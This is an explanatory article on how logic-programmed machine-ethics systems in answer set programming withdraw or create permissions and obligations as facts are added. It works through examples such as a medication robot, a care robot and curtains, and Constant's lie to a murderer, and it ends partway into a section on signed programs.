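# How new facts revise permissions and obligations in logic-programmed ethics systems

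## What is a logic-programmed ethics system?

A logic-programmed ethics system is software that stores moral rules as a logic program. It applies these rules to a set of statements about a particular case, called the fact base, to derive whether an action is permitted, forbidden or obligatory. This conclusion is called the verdict, and it is undetermined if the program derives none of the three. Such systems belong to machine ethics, a field that tries to build machines that can work out which action is morally right.

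In most of these systems, a condition can hold because the program cannot derive the opposite. Adding one fact may therefore remove a permission, even if the rules stay the same. A reversal is a change in the verdict on the same action between two fact bases or two versions of the rules.

### Facts, rules and derivation

A logic program is a list of rules. Saptawijaya and Pereira, in *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics*, read a rule as "H is true, if B is true", where H is a conclusion and B a list of conditions separated by commas. A fact is a rule with no conditions. Programmers type the "if" as a colon and a dash:

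```
connected(cagliari) :- hub(rome), link(rome, cagliari).
```

In an example from *Answer Set Programming*, a primer by Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner, Cagliari is a connected airport if Rome is a hub and a link runs from Rome to Cagliari. Capital letters are variables, so a rule about X and Y is shorthand for all the rules produced by replacing X and Y with names.

Derivation runs in rounds. If a program contains the rules "a :- b" and "b :- c" and the fact c, the first round yields c, the second adds b, the third adds a, and later rounds add nothing. The result, {a, b, c}, is the program's least model, the smallest set of statements that satisfies every rule. If "b :- a" replaces "b :- c", the least model is just {c}, because a can be derived only from b, and b only from a. The set {a, b, c} still satisfies every rule, but the least model excludes anything without independent support,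 such as a permission whose only ground is itself. Every program without negation has exactly one least model.

### Negation as failure

Because positive conditions alone cannot express "unless", logic programs use negation as failure. The negated condition, written "not p", holds when p cannot be derived. To evaluate it, a proof procedure separately tries to prove p. The condition fails if any route to p works and succeeds if all of them fail.

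This relies on the closed-world assumption that whatever is not derivable is false. A textbook section, *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, illustrates it with the wiring of a house. The user lists the switches that are up, and the system takes every other switch to be down. This saves typing, but it is sound only if a missing entry means that the switch is down, not that nobody checked it. Under the opposite policy, the open-world assumption, the system draws no conclusion from a missing entry.

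The same text gives the closed-world assumption an exact form, known as Clark's completion. If the rules for a have the bodies b₁ to bₙ, the completion turns "if" into "if and only if":

a ↔ b₁ ∨ … ∨ bₙ

If an atom a (a simple statement) has no rules, the completion makes it false by adding a ↔ false. The completion works well unless atoms depend on themselves through negation. The rules "a :- not b" and "b :- not a" give a ↔ ¬b, which means that exactly one of a and b is true but doesn't determine which. The rule "a :- not a" gives a ↔ ¬a, which is a contradiction.

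### Answer sets

In *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming* (1988), Gelfond and Lifschitz proposed a test that also covers programs with such circles. The test identifies answer sets, or stable models, which are sets of conclusions that a program with negation supports as a whole. To apply it, one guesses a candidate set M and then checks it.

1. Delete every rule that has a condition "not q" where q is in M. The candidate blocks these rules.
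2. Delete the "not" conditions from the rules that remain.
3. Work out the least model of what is left, which contains no negation. This remainder is the reduct of the program with respect to M.

M is an answer set exactly when the least model of the reduct is M itself. The primer works the test on a program about one man, with two rules and one fact. Stripped of names and variables, it comes to this:

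```
man.
husband :- man, not single.
single  :- man, not husband.
```

The candidate {man, single} contains "single", so the rule for "husband" is deleted. It does not contain "husband", so the rule for "single" stays but loses its "not" condition, becoming "single :- man". The least model of this reduct is {man, single}, which matches the candidate. The candidate {man, husband} matches by the same steps. The candidate {man} fails because both rules stay without their "not" conditions, which makes the least model {man, single, husband}. The candidate {man, single, husband} also fails because both rules are deleted, leaving only the fact "man".

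This program therefore has two answer sets, while "p :- not p" has none, because the reduct yields p if one guesses the empty set and nothing if one guesses {p}. Gelfond and Lifschitz held that their semantics did not apply to either kind of program, since neither has a single intended model. As Lierler (2024) recounts in *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs*, Marek and Truszczyński, and separately Niemelä, proposed in 1999 to treat each answer set as one solution to a search problem. Answer set programming grew out of this proposal, and most of the ethics systems described below use it.

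If a program has several answer sets, one may contain a prohibition that another lacks, so the designer has to choose how to reach a verdict. Brave reasoning accepts any statement that appears in at least one answer set, so it forbids the action. Cautious reasoning accepts only statements that appear in all of them, so it does not derive the prohibition. A program with no answer set is worse, because on the literal definition cautious reasoning then accepts every statement. A sensible system checks for this case first. A program avoids these problems if it is stratified, meaning that no chain of rules leads from a statement back to itself through a "not", because a stratified program always has exactly one answer set.

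### Losing a conclusion by learning something

Classical logic is monotonic: whatever follows from some premises still follows when one adds more. If Socrates is human and all humans are mortal, no further information about Socrates makes the conclusion stop following. Reasoning is nonmonotonic when added information can remove a conclusion, and negation as failure makes logic programs nonmonotonic. Eiter and colleagues give a minimal case:

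```
p(a).
r(X) :- p(X), not q(X).
```

The only answer set is {p(a), r(a)}. If the fact q(a) is added, the only answer set becomes {p(a), q(a)}. r(a) no longer follows, although the rules have not changed.

A lost conclusion can also come back. *Complete Knowledge Assumption* describes a purchasing agent that collects information about a holiday resort. With no information, the agent infers that the resort is away from the beach. When it learns that the resort is on the beach, it drops this conclusion and infers that guests can swim there. It drops that conclusion too when it learns that the beach lies in an enclosed bay by a big city, because a rule makes such bays an exception. Then it learns that the resort is in British Columbia, which another rule makes an exception to the exception, so it again infers that guests can swim. The same pattern of rules can govern a permission.

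### Strong negation and the railroad crossing

"Not p" holds both when p is false and when the program contains no information about p. In 1991 Gelfond and Lifschitz extended the language to separate these cases by adding strong negation, written "-p", which means that p is false. "-p" holds only when the program can derive it, which requires a fact or a rule with "-p" as its conclusion.

| What the program derives | not p | -p |
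|---|---|---|
| p | fails | fails |
| -p | holds | holds |
| neither | holds | fails |

A program that derives both p and -p has no answer set.

The standard illustration of what hangs on the bottom row is John McCarthy's railroad crossing. An agent has the instruction to cross the rails if no train approaches. Eiter and colleagues encode it in two ways:

```
walk :- at(A,L), crossing(L), not train_approaches(L).
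walk :- at(A,L), crossing(L), -train_approaches(L).
```

Suppose the agent stands at a crossing and has no report about trains. With the "not train" rule, it derives "walk", even if a train is coming that it has failed to perceive. Once a report of the train arrives, the program can no longer derive "walk". With the "-train" rule, the agent walks only if it receives a report that the track is clear, so it stays put both before and after the report of the train. The primer recommends the "-train" rule where mistakes are this serious, since an unperceived train could be disastrous for the agent.

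That preference means somebody or something has to supply the negative fact. It also changes what happens when information conflicts. If the fact base already contains "-train_approaches" and a report adds "train_approaches", the program has no answer set until someone removes one of the two statements. The conflict is therefore at least visible, which it would not be if the program simply withdrew "walk".

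Nor does the choice of negation in a single rule settle the matter. Gelfond and Lifschitz pointed out that one can write the closed-world assumption for a statement p as a rule of its own:

```
-p :- not p.
```

If the program includes this rule for "train_approaches", the two encodings behave alike. With no report, the program derives that no train approaches, and the agent walks. So a designer who writes "-train" in the crossing rule still gets the risky behaviour if another rule fills gaps this way.

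### Two readings of "not"

The test for answer sets determines what a program derives, but not how a person should put "not train_approaches" into words. Gelfond and Lifschitz gave two accounts of this, which Lierler compares.

In the 1988 account, for programs without strong negation, "not p" means that p is false. Every query gets the answer yes or no, and any statement missing from the answer set is false. If the only statements in question are that Mary is a student and that John is a student, the answer set {student(mary)} means that Mary is a student and John is not. In the 1991 account, "not p" means that p is not known. Queries can also get the answer "unknown", and the same answer set leaves open whether John is a student. Gelfond and Lifschitz gave the example of the one-rule program "-q :- not p", which they explained to mean that q is false if there is no evidence that p is true.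 Its only answer set is {-q}, so the program should answer "no" to a query about q and "unknown" to a query about p.

The division between the two years is less sharp than this suggests. In 1988 Gelfond and Lifschitz already described stable models as sets of beliefs that a rational agent might hold, and in discussing an earlier translation of logic programs they took a negated condition to mean that the program gives no grounds for believing the statement. Lierler's explanation is that in a program without strong negation, the agent counts everything it does not believe as false. Its beliefs then fit exactly one state of the world, so describing the beliefs amounts to describing the world. This equivalence fails when statements can also be unknown, because the beliefs may then fit more than one state of the world.

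The derivation is the same under both readings, but the explanation of the verdict differs. In the crossing example, the 1988 reading explains that the agent walks because no train was coming, while the 1991 reading explains that it walks because it knew of no train. If there was a train all along, only the 1991 explanation is true.

### Obligation, permission and prohibition

The vocabulary of verdicts comes from deontic logic, the logic of what one must, may and must not do. Deontic logicians usually take obligation as basic and define the others from it. Writing OB p for "it is obligatory that p":

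- p is forbidden when OB ¬p, that is, when it is obligatory that p not happen;
- p is permitted when ¬OB ¬p, that is, when it is not obligatory that p not happen;
- p is optional when it is neither obligatory nor forbidden.

Standard deontic logic adds the axiom that whatever is obligatory is permitted, but not that whatever is obligatory happens. Someone who leaves a parking fine unpaid, for example, is still obliged to pay it.

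These definitions contain negation in two places, before the proposition and before the operator OB, and logic programs have two kinds of negation. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) translates negation before the proposition as strong negation, and negation before the operator as negation as failure. "p is permitted" therefore becomes "not -p". An obligation to do p whenever q holds becomes a constraint, a rule with no conclusion, which rules out every answer set that contains q without p.

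Under this translation, a permission is weak: it holds because the program cannot derive a prohibition of the action. A new fact can therefore remove the permission by making the prohibition derivable. Other permissions are strong, meaning that a rule grants them.

### Who has built such systems, and why

Machine ethicists turned to nonmonotonic logic because moral rules have exceptions, and nobody can list them all beforehand. Such rules are defeasible, meaning that their conclusions hold unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats them.

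Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, asked how a machine might apply Kant's categorical imperative, the demand to act only on a maxim that one could will as a universal law. He considered three versions: one that deduces actions directly from facts, one that uses nonmonotonic logic and commonsense reasoning, and one that resembles belief revision. Nonmonotonic logic is relevant because a maxim can have conditions that defeat it. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) note in their survey, *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, that the proposal was not implemented.

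Luís Moniz Pereira and several co-authors wrote working prototypes. Saptawijaya and Pereira describe one, QUALM, and apply it to trolley problems. In these problems, someone can save five people from a runaway trolley, but one other person will die as a result. QUALM can adopt a new moral rule that overrides one it currently follows, and a later rule can override the new one. Saptawijaya and Pereira connect this with T. M. Scanlon's view that moral principles generally admit exceptions that one has to justify to others. In one of their cases, a trolley is diverted onto a side track that loops back towards the five, and only the body of a man on the loop will stop it. The Doctrine of Double Effect forbids this diversion because it uses a harm as a means. The Doctrine of Triple Effect allows an action done because a harm will occur, provided the agent does not act in order that it occur. An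 update that adds support for this second doctrine makes the diversion permissible.

In *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (2017), Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia objected that in earlier programs of this kind, the programmer had already made the moral judgements. In one of Pereira's programs, for example, a statement attached to each action specified whether it was intentional killing. Their own framework, written in answer set programming, first models what happens and what causes it. It then assesses which events are good and which actions are right, and outputs the set of permissible actions. They chose a nonmonotonic logic because other options, indirect consequences or extenuating circumstances can overturn a moral judgement.

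Their rules also show how much a single "not" can decide. Here is the one that makes an event good with respect to a right M, where X stands for the people the event involves:

```
good(E,X,M) :- effect(E,involves(X)),
               not effect(E,neg(M)), right(M).
```

In Berreby and colleagues' framework, any event that involves people counts as good with respect to a right unless the program derives that the event violates it. An event that violates the right therefore still counts as good if nobody has entered the violation. Berreby and colleagues left no middle ground because they held that an event either violates a right or does not. Under their rules for values, such as those of a workplace, an event is good if it displays the value, bad if it displays the value's negation, and neutral if it does neither. The argument from exceptions supports using some nonmonotonic logic, but it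 doesn't settle which missing facts a designer should read as "no", and this framework treats missing facts differently for rights and for values.

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, applied answer set programming to a customer-service chatbot. Company codes of conduct are too abstract to apply directly, so the system learned detailed rules from examples that a trainer had judged. The first example was an unsupported claim that a product is a healthy way to lose weight, and from it the system formed the rule that every answer is unethical. The second was an acceptable answer backed by evidence, and the system narrowed the rule to answers without supporting evidence. A well-supported answer therefore stopped being unethical because the system revised its rule, not because the facts changed. In the printed examples, the trainer enters the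 lack of evidence as an explicit fact; the system does not infer it when no evidence is listed. The experiment was preliminary and used a small set of examples.

These research prototypes are now part of the field's history, but similar work continues. The deontic translation by Gupta and colleagues appeared in 2025, as did Pedro Cabalar and Ovidio Manteiga's deolingo, which extends answer set programming with deontic reasoning. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (December 2025) develops a proof calculus with separate sets of rules for defaults, obligations and permissions. In Tummala and Inclezan's *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025), agents reason about the penalties for breaking a policy. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) addresses how agents that reason about policies can explain their actions.

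## How does a new fact withdraw a permission or create an obligation?

Three rules are enough to show a permission disappear, an obligation arise, and a further fact undo both changes. The program below is an invented example about a robot that may or may not give a patient a drug.

```
permitted(give)     :- prescribed, not forbidden(give).
forbidden(give)     :- allergic, not desensitised.
obliged(call_nurse) :- prescribed, forbidden(give), not nurse_told.
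```

The permission rule lets the robot give the drug if a doctor has prescribed it and the program cannot derive a prohibition. The prohibition rule forbids giving it to an allergic patient, unless the fact base lists the patient as desensitised, meaning that treatment has made the drug tolerable. The call rule obliges the robot to call a nurse if it must not carry out a prescription and nobody has told the nurse. Gupta and colleagues write defaults with exceptions in the same form. For example, a bird flies if it is not an exception, and penguins are exceptions.

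The program is stratified, so it has exactly one answer set for every fact base. One can work out the verdicts from the bottom up, starting with the prohibition, because the permission and the obligation both depend on it.

### Computing the verdicts

Suppose the fact base contains only "prescribed". The prohibition rule requires "allergic", which is missing, and no other rule concludes "forbidden(give)". Therefore "not forbidden(give)" holds, and the program derives "permitted(give)". The call rule requires the prohibition, so it derives nothing.

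When "allergic" is added to the fact base, the program derives "forbidden(give)", because there is no entry for "desensitised" and so "not desensitised" holds. The condition "not forbidden(give)" now fails, so the program can no longer derive the permission. The prohibition also satisfies the call rule's missing condition, so the program derives "obliged(call_nurse)".

The test for answer sets rules out the old verdict. If the permission still stood, the candidate would be {prescribed, allergic, permitted(give)}. This set contains none of the statements that the rules negate, so the reduct keeps all three rules without their "not" conditions. The least model of the reduct contains the permission, but also "forbidden(give)" and "obliged(call_nurse)". It differs from the candidate, so the candidate is not an answer set.

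If "desensitised" is then added, the prohibition rule no longer applies, so the program can't derive "forbidden(give)" and the permission returns. The obligation to call the nurse disappears because it depended on the prohibition.

If we add "nurse_told" instead of "desensitised", the prohibition stays, so the permission does not return. Only the call rule contains "not nurse_told", so only the obligation to call disappears.

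| Fact base | Giving the drug | Calling the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| prescribed | permitted | not obligatory |
| prescribed, allergic | forbidden | obligatory |
| prescribed, allergic, desensitised | permitted | not obligatory |
| prescribed, allergic, nurse_told | forbidden | not obligatory |

The program's verdict depends only on the facts it currently has, not on the order in which they arrived. If the record of the allergy arrives before the record of the desensitisation, the robot loses permission to give the drug and then regains it. If the records arrive in the opposite order, the robot has permission throughout. The final facts, and therefore the final verdict, are the same in both cases.

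### Defeat, triggering, reinstatement and discharge

The updates in the medication program follow four patterns.

A new fact defeats a conclusion when it makes one of the conclusion's "not" conditions fail, so that the conclusion no longer follows. "Allergic" defeats the permission to give the drug by triggering the prohibition against giving it, although the permission rule never mentions allergies.

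A new fact triggers, or creates, an obligation when it completes the obligation's conditions. The fact "allergic" triggers the obligation to call the nurse, so one fact can defeat a permission and trigger an obligation at the same time.

A conclusion is reinstated when a new fact defeats whatever had defeated it. Adding "desensitised" reinstates the permission by removing the prohibition. The permission depends on "allergic" through one "not" and on "desensitised" through two, so "allergic" withdraws the permission and "desensitised" restores it.

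An obligation is discharged when somebody does what it requires. The fact "Nurse_told" discharges the obligation to call, even though the reason for calling, a prescription that the robot must not carry out, still exists.

The derivation alone does not show whether an obligation was discharged or defeated, because a "not" condition fails in both cases. If a programmer replaced "nurse_told" with "night_shift" everywhere, the solver would perform the same steps, but the robot would not have to call at night under that rule. "nurse_told" counts as a discharge because of what it means, and the program records that meaning only in the name. The obligation to call can also end without being discharged, since "desensitised" removes it even if nobody has spoken to the nurse, because there is no longer anything to report.

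A fact's effect also depends on what the fact base already contains, so it is misleading to call a fact permission-removing or duty-creating without saying which other facts are present. "Desensitised" has no effect for a patient with no recorded allergy, and "nurse_told" has none unless the program would otherwise derive the obligation to call. "Allergic" without "prescribed" yields a prohibition but no obligation, because there is no prescription to query.

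### Obligations that need no negation

The call rule contains a "not", but an obligation can also arise from positive conditions alone. Suppose the programmer replaces the call rule with this one:

```
obliged(call_nurse) :- prescribed, allergic.
```

Adding "allergic" still triggers the obligation, but this step is monotonic. The new fact adds a conclusion without removing any, and no later fact, including "desensitised" and "nurse_told", can remove the obligation.

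Something else does change, however. Before the robot learned of the allergy, it was free not to call. Gupta and colleagues have a separate verdict for this, "omissible", which applies to an action when it is not obligatory to do it. They translate the negation in that definition as negation as failure, as they do for permission. In the medication program, the robot's freedom not to call therefore amounts to "not obliged(call_nurse)". It is a weak permission, and it ends once the obligation becomes derivable. If the programmer writes this freedom out as a rule, the program becomes nonmonotonic again:

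```
permitted(not_call) :- not obliged(call_nurse).
```

So every new obligation costs the agent a weak permission, even if the rule that creates the obligation contains no negation.

The price of the purely positive rule is that the obligation never ends. Another approach is to describe obligations as effects of actions. Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026), in *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, use a logic in which every changeable statement carries a label for the situation where it holds, and a situation is the sequence of actions so far. In their main example, an agent who unlocks a door thereby acquires an obligation to get it locked again. They define obligation with a relation O between situations:

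Oblg(φ, s) = for every situation s′, if O(s′, s), then φ holds in s′

A formula φ is obligatory in a situation s if φ holds in every situation deontically accessible from s, roughly those in which the agent's duties are met. An action that creates an obligation changes which situations are accessible. The obligation then persists until something explicitly ends it.

Unlocking the door resembles triggering, and the explicit stop resembles discharge. Unlike statements in the medication program, each statement here names its situation, so "the door must get locked" can be true after the unlocking and false before it, and the program need not retract anything. The medication program handles a new fact in the same way whether the world has changed (somebody has just told the nurse) or the robot has learned something that was true all along (the patient was always allergic).

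### The care robot and the curtains

In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) turned a rule for a nursing-home robot into a logic program. When a user asks the robot to open the curtains, it should open them. If the user is undressed, however, the robot should keep the curtains closed and say why. If the undressed user is also highly distressed, the robot should open the curtains after all. These clauses reflect concerns about the user's wishes, the user's privacy and the harm that a refusal might do.

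Their program has four rules. With full words in place of the original letters and variables, they are:

```
obliged(open)        :- asked, dressed.
obliged(open)        :- asked, not dressed, distressed.
obliged(keep_closed) :- asked, not dressed, not distressed.
obliged(explain)     :- asked, not dressed, not distressed.
```

With "asked" as the only fact, the program derives that the robot must keep the curtains closed and explain why. Adding "distressed" makes the condition "not distressed" fail, which defeats both duties, and the second rule now yields a duty to open the curtains. When Troquard and colleagues ran this case with no entry for the user's clothes, the solver returned one answer set, which contained the obligation to open the curtains. Adding "dressed" instead of "distressed" also produces a duty to open them, but through the first rule.

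The reversal needs the second rule. Without it, a request from a distressed and undressed user would produce no duty, because "distressed" would still defeat the duty to keep the curtains closed and nothing would replace that duty.

The clause about distress reads like reinstatement in English, since it brings back the original duty to open the curtains, but the program implements it by triggering, with a separate rule that creates the duty afresh. A programmer could get the same verdicts by reinstatement, using one rule that obliges the robot to open the curtains unless it must keep them closed and a second rule specifying when it must keep them closed. The pattern therefore depends on how the program is written, and people who agree on the moral rule can still disagree about which pattern it follows.

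The program also assumes the user is undressed when the fact "dressed" is missing. If the robot's camera fails, the robot will keep the curtains closed and give a fully dressed user a message about being undressed, but this error protects privacy. When "distressed" is missing, however, the program assumes the user is calm, so undetected distress does not affect its decision. If the programmer had used "undressed" instead of "dressed", the robot with the broken camera would open the curtains.

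This behaviour comes from the logic program and not from the moral rule. Troquard and colleagues also translated the rule into classical logic:

(asked ∧ dressed → open)
∧ (asked ∧ ¬dressed ∧ ¬distressed → keep_closed ∧ explain)
∧ (asked ∧ ¬dressed ∧ distressed → open)

With classical negation, a request alone does not determine whether the robot must open the curtains or keep them closed, because a lack of information does not make a negated statement true. The robot must keep the curtains closed only if the premises state that the user is neither dressed nor distressed. If a distressed user asks for the curtains to be opened, the robot must open them, whatever the user is wearing. Adding a premise never removes a conclusion, but a robot with incomplete information often gets no instruction.

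#### Exceptions inside exceptions

Troquard and colleagues follow the philosopher W. V. O. Quine in reading "p unless q" as "if not q, then p". This leaves open what happens if q is true. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" does not imply that she stays away if she is in Rome, since she might attend remotely. A clause beginning with "in which case" states what follows if the exception holds.

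*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) argues that treating "unless" as a connective leads to inconsistencies, because p ∨ q ∨ r is not equivalent to (p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ r). This problem concerns chains of "unless" with no explicit grouping. The compiled rules for the curtains avoid it by nesting each exception inside the one before it and then listing the full conditions for every duty. With this nesting, distress matters only if the user is undressed, which is harmless here because the robot must open the curtains for a dressed user anyway.

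The nesting can matter more in other rules. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) wrote nine rules of this type for a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes through diet and exercise programmes, and tried them in simulation and on a real robot. Their software is a state machine, not a logic program, but its rules have the same structure. For example, if a patient asks for food outside mealtimes, the robot must explain why the patient has to wait. If the patient's glucose is also low, the robot must instead provide an approved snack and inform the nurse.

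Under their training rule, if the patient is not exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. The rule has three exceptions. If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, the robot must offer encouragement. If it has already encouraged the patient, it must ask through its screen how the patient wants to proceed. If the patient also has physical problems caused by the exercises, it must suspend the session and alert the nurse. Like "nurse_told", "already encouraged" ends a duty by recording that the robot has done it, but it also creates a new duty.

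Each exception counts only if all the earlier ones apply. If a patient completes the expected repetitions and then stops in pain, the fact about physical problems has no effect, because the exception about missed repetitions does not apply. Under the rule, the robot should still show the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot would not call a nurse whenever a patient merely lost motivation. They leave severe physical problems to the robot's other software. The rule's safety therefore depends on that software, and anyone who reviewed the rule alone would miss this dependence.

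### Lying to a murderer

In the 1790s Immanuel Kant and the political writer Benjamin Constant argued about whether one may lie to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding. Constant held that general principles give way to more specific ones, and that one owes the truth only to people who deserve it. Kant replied that one must always tell the truth, even to the murderer. In *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics*, Ganascia (2007) wrote both positions as answer set programs, along with a third position inspired by Aristotle.

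The central rules of the program for Constant, with shortened names, are:

```
principle(truth) :- not undeserving.
principle(lie)   :- undeserving.
undeserving      :- worst_consequence(truth,C), worse(C,lie).
```

The person who asks is undeserving if the worst consequence of telling the truth is worse than a lie. The program also contains a ranking rule, under which murder is worse than any action unless a statement says that it is better:

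```
worse(murder,A) :- not better(murder,A).
```

The outcome depends on the fact "consequence(truth, murder)", which means that telling the truth will lead to a murder. Without this fact, telling the truth has no consequence except itself, which the program does not rank as worse than lying. The program therefore cannot derive "undeserving", and the truth principle applies. When the fact is added, the worst consequence of telling the truth is murder. Nothing in the program ranks murder as better than a lie, so the ranking rule makes it worse, and the program derives "undeserving". This defeats the truth principle and makes the principle that calls for a lie apply. Ganascia reports that every answer set then contains the lie.

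A new statement about values can reverse the program's verdict, just as a new statement about the case can. The ranking rule lets the program derive that a lie is better than betraying a friend without an explicit statement, which Ganascia counts in its favour. But if "better(murder, lie)" were added, the program could no longer derive that murder is worse, and the truth principle would apply again.

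In the Aristotelian program, the agent compares the consequences of the available actions and picks the least unjust. When the program's only facts about lying and murder are that both are bad, the agent tells the truth in half of the answer sets and lies in the other half. Adding the statement that a lie is better than a murder removes all the answer sets in which the agent tells the truth. Unlike "allergic" in the medication program, this statement settles a choice between answer sets that the rules had left open.

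The Kantian program requires the agent to tell the truth with or without the murder, because it tests whether everyone could adopt the agent's maxim without destroying trust, regardless of the consequences of this particular answer. A fact can change a verdict only if some rule refers to it, directly or through other rules. In *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022) use a decision about compulsory vaccination as a practical example. The ethical assessment should change if a significant part of the population is allergic to the vaccine, and change again if most of the allergic people belong to one gender or ethnic group. An agent has to be able to take such details into account, and they argue that existing systems are far from handling this complexity. They attribute much of the problem to programs that link actions directly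 to outcomes without modelling the causes in between.

#### Which fact makes someone undeserving?

Ganascia and several co-authors have since built a more general program. Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, apply it to Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which soldiers interrogate a prisoner, Pablo, about where his comrade Ramon is hiding. For theories like Constant's, permission depends on two rules, given here in simplified form:

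```
impermissible(A) :- violated(A,P), not exception(A,P).
permissible(A)   :- not impermissible(A).
```

An action is permissible unless it violates a principle P, and even then it is permissible if an exception applies. The medication program has the same two layers, where the allergy corresponds to the violation and the desensitisation to the exception.

Icard and colleagues compare two versions of the exception that permits lying. One excuses a lie if the person asking has murderous intent, recorded in the fact base as "murderer". The other excuses a lie if honesty would have worse consequences. Both versions permit Pablo to lie to the soldiers. In a variant of the story, the person asking is a good friend who is not a murderer by nature but has a private motive to kill Ramon. They encode this variant by deleting the "murderer" facts, without changing any rules. The version based on murderous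 intent now forbids the lie, while the version based on consequences still permits it.

Ganascia's 2007 program would decide this case by its consequences, because it infers that someone doesn't deserve the truth from what telling them would lead to. Both approaches express Constant's idea that some people have no right to the truth, but they make that depend on different facts, so an update that reverses one verdict can leave the other unchanged.

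#### A duty to correct an honest mistake

New facts can also create duties about an agent's past statements. In *Honest but Wrong* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026), a legal assistant tells a client that the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. The assistant believes this, but the rule it relies on is out of date and the real deadline is 15 days. A ban on lying does not help the client, because the assistant was honest when it spoke and the ban does not specify whether it must correct itself later. Icard and colleagues therefore add a duty of persistent honesty, which forbids a speaker from leaving the listener believing something that the speaker no longer believes. When the assistant learns the current deadline, it acquires a duty to retract its statement, and retracting it discharges the duty.

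They also evaluate the case by its consequences, counting a missed deadline as a harm of −3. The client relies on the wrong date and suffers this harm unless the assistant retracts, so retraction is the only permissible choice. But the rule for a successful correction contains the condition "not too_late". Once "too_late" enters the fact base, the client suffers the same harm whether or not the assistant retracts. Both choices then score −3, so silence becomes permissible and the duty to retract ends unfulfilled. Under persistent honesty, the duty remains, because that principle depends on what the assistant believes and has told the client, not on whether the correction can still save the appeal.

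## Can one tell in advance which facts will reverse a verdict?

One can tell to some extent. The medication program has four possible facts, so anyone can run it on all 16 fact bases and list every reversal. With 40 possible facts there are about a trillion fact bases, which is too many to run. But the rules alone often show that a fact cannot remove a particular verdict, or cannot create it, whatever else the fact base contains.

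### Counting negations

The method starts from a dependency graph. Each statement is a point in the graph, and an arrow runs from the conclusion of every rule to each of its conditions. The arrow is negative if the condition follows a "not" and positive otherwise. These are the arrows in the medication program:

| From | Positive arrows to | Negative arrows to |
|---|---|---|
| permitted(give) | prescribed | forbidden(give) |
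| forbidden(give) | allergic | desensitised |
| obliged(call_nurse) | prescribed, forbidden(give) | nurse_told |

Apt and Bol (1994), in *Logic Programming and Negation*, say that one statement depends evenly on another if some path between them crosses an even number of negative arrows, including zero, and oddly if some path crosses an odd number. A statement can depend on another both evenly and oddly, because several paths may connect them.

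Suppose the program has no cycles through negation. If every path from a verdict to a fact in the dependency graph contains an even number of negations, adding the fact cannot remove the verdict. If every path contains an odd number, adding the fact cannot create the verdict. If some paths are even and others odd, we cannot rule out either change from the graph alone. If there is no path, adding the fact does not affect the verdict.

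In the medication program there is at most one path from each verdict to each fact, and these are the numbers of negations on it:

| Verdict | prescribed | allergic | desensitised | nurse_told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| permitted(give) | 0 | 1 | 2 | no path |
| forbidden(give) | no path | 0 | 1 | no path |
| obliged(call_nurse) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Whatever other facts the system holds, learning of an allergy can never make the drug permitted, and learning of a desensitisation can never make it forbidden. Telling the nurse can end the obligation to call but can never create it. Deleting a fact can change a verdict only in the opposite direction from adding it, so removing "allergic" from the record can never take away the robot's permission.

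A statement is even if all its paths to the new fact f are even, and odd if they are all odd. The proof works upwards through the layers of the program, showing at each layer both that adding f removes no even statement and that it creates no odd one.

Suppose a rule derived an even statement before f was added. The rule's negated conditions are odd or have no path to f. They also lie in a lower layer, since there are no cycles through negation, so the proof has already shown that adding f did not make them true. Every "not" in the rule therefore still holds. The positive conditions are even or have no path to f, and the program derived them in an earlier round, so they still hold by the same reasoning. The rule therefore still applies, and the program still derives the statement.

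If the program can derive an odd statement with f present, it could already derive that statement without f. In the rule that derives it, the negated conditions are even or unaffected. They are not derivable with f, so they were not derivable without it, because adding f would not have removed them. The positive conditions are odd or unaffected, and f did not create those.

### What the graph cannot show

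The test proves that certain changes are impossible. It never proves that a change will happen, which depends on the other facts. Suppose the hospital adds a rule that a desensitised patient may receive the drug only under observation:

```
forbidden(give) :- desensitised, not observed.
```

The permission now depends on "desensitised" through an even number of negations via the old rule and an odd number via the new one. Adding "desensitised" restores the permission for an allergic patient under observation but removes it for a patient with a prescription and no other entries.

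However, mixed paths do not always mean that both effects are possible. In the care robot's curtain program, the duty to open the curtains depends on "dressed" positively through the rule for dressed users and negatively through the rule for undressed users in distress. But "dressed" can never remove the duty, because whenever it blocks the distress rule it satisfies the other one. Deleting "not dressed" from the distress rule removes the odd path without changing the cases in which the program yields the duty. Because the graph depends on how the rules are written, two programs with identical verdicts can give different results on the test.

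The graph's level of detail also matters. In *On Signings and the Well-Founded Semantics*, Maher (2021) builds the graph from predicates such as "forbidden", without their arguments, and notes that it can also be built from individual statements such as "forbidden(give)". The predicate graph is quick to construct, but it doesn't distinguish between prohibitions on different actions. A rule that forbids withholding a drug unless giving it is forbidden would look like a prohibition that depends negatively on itself. This apparent cycle disappears when "forbidden(withhold)" and "forbidden(give)" are separate points in the graph.

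### Signed programs

The parity test assumes that the program has one answer set. A related condition, that the program is signed, also covers some programs with several. A program is signed if its statements can be divided into two groups so that each rule's conclusion and positive conditions are in one group and its negated conditions are in the other. Kenneth Kunen introduced these divisions, called signings, in 1989.

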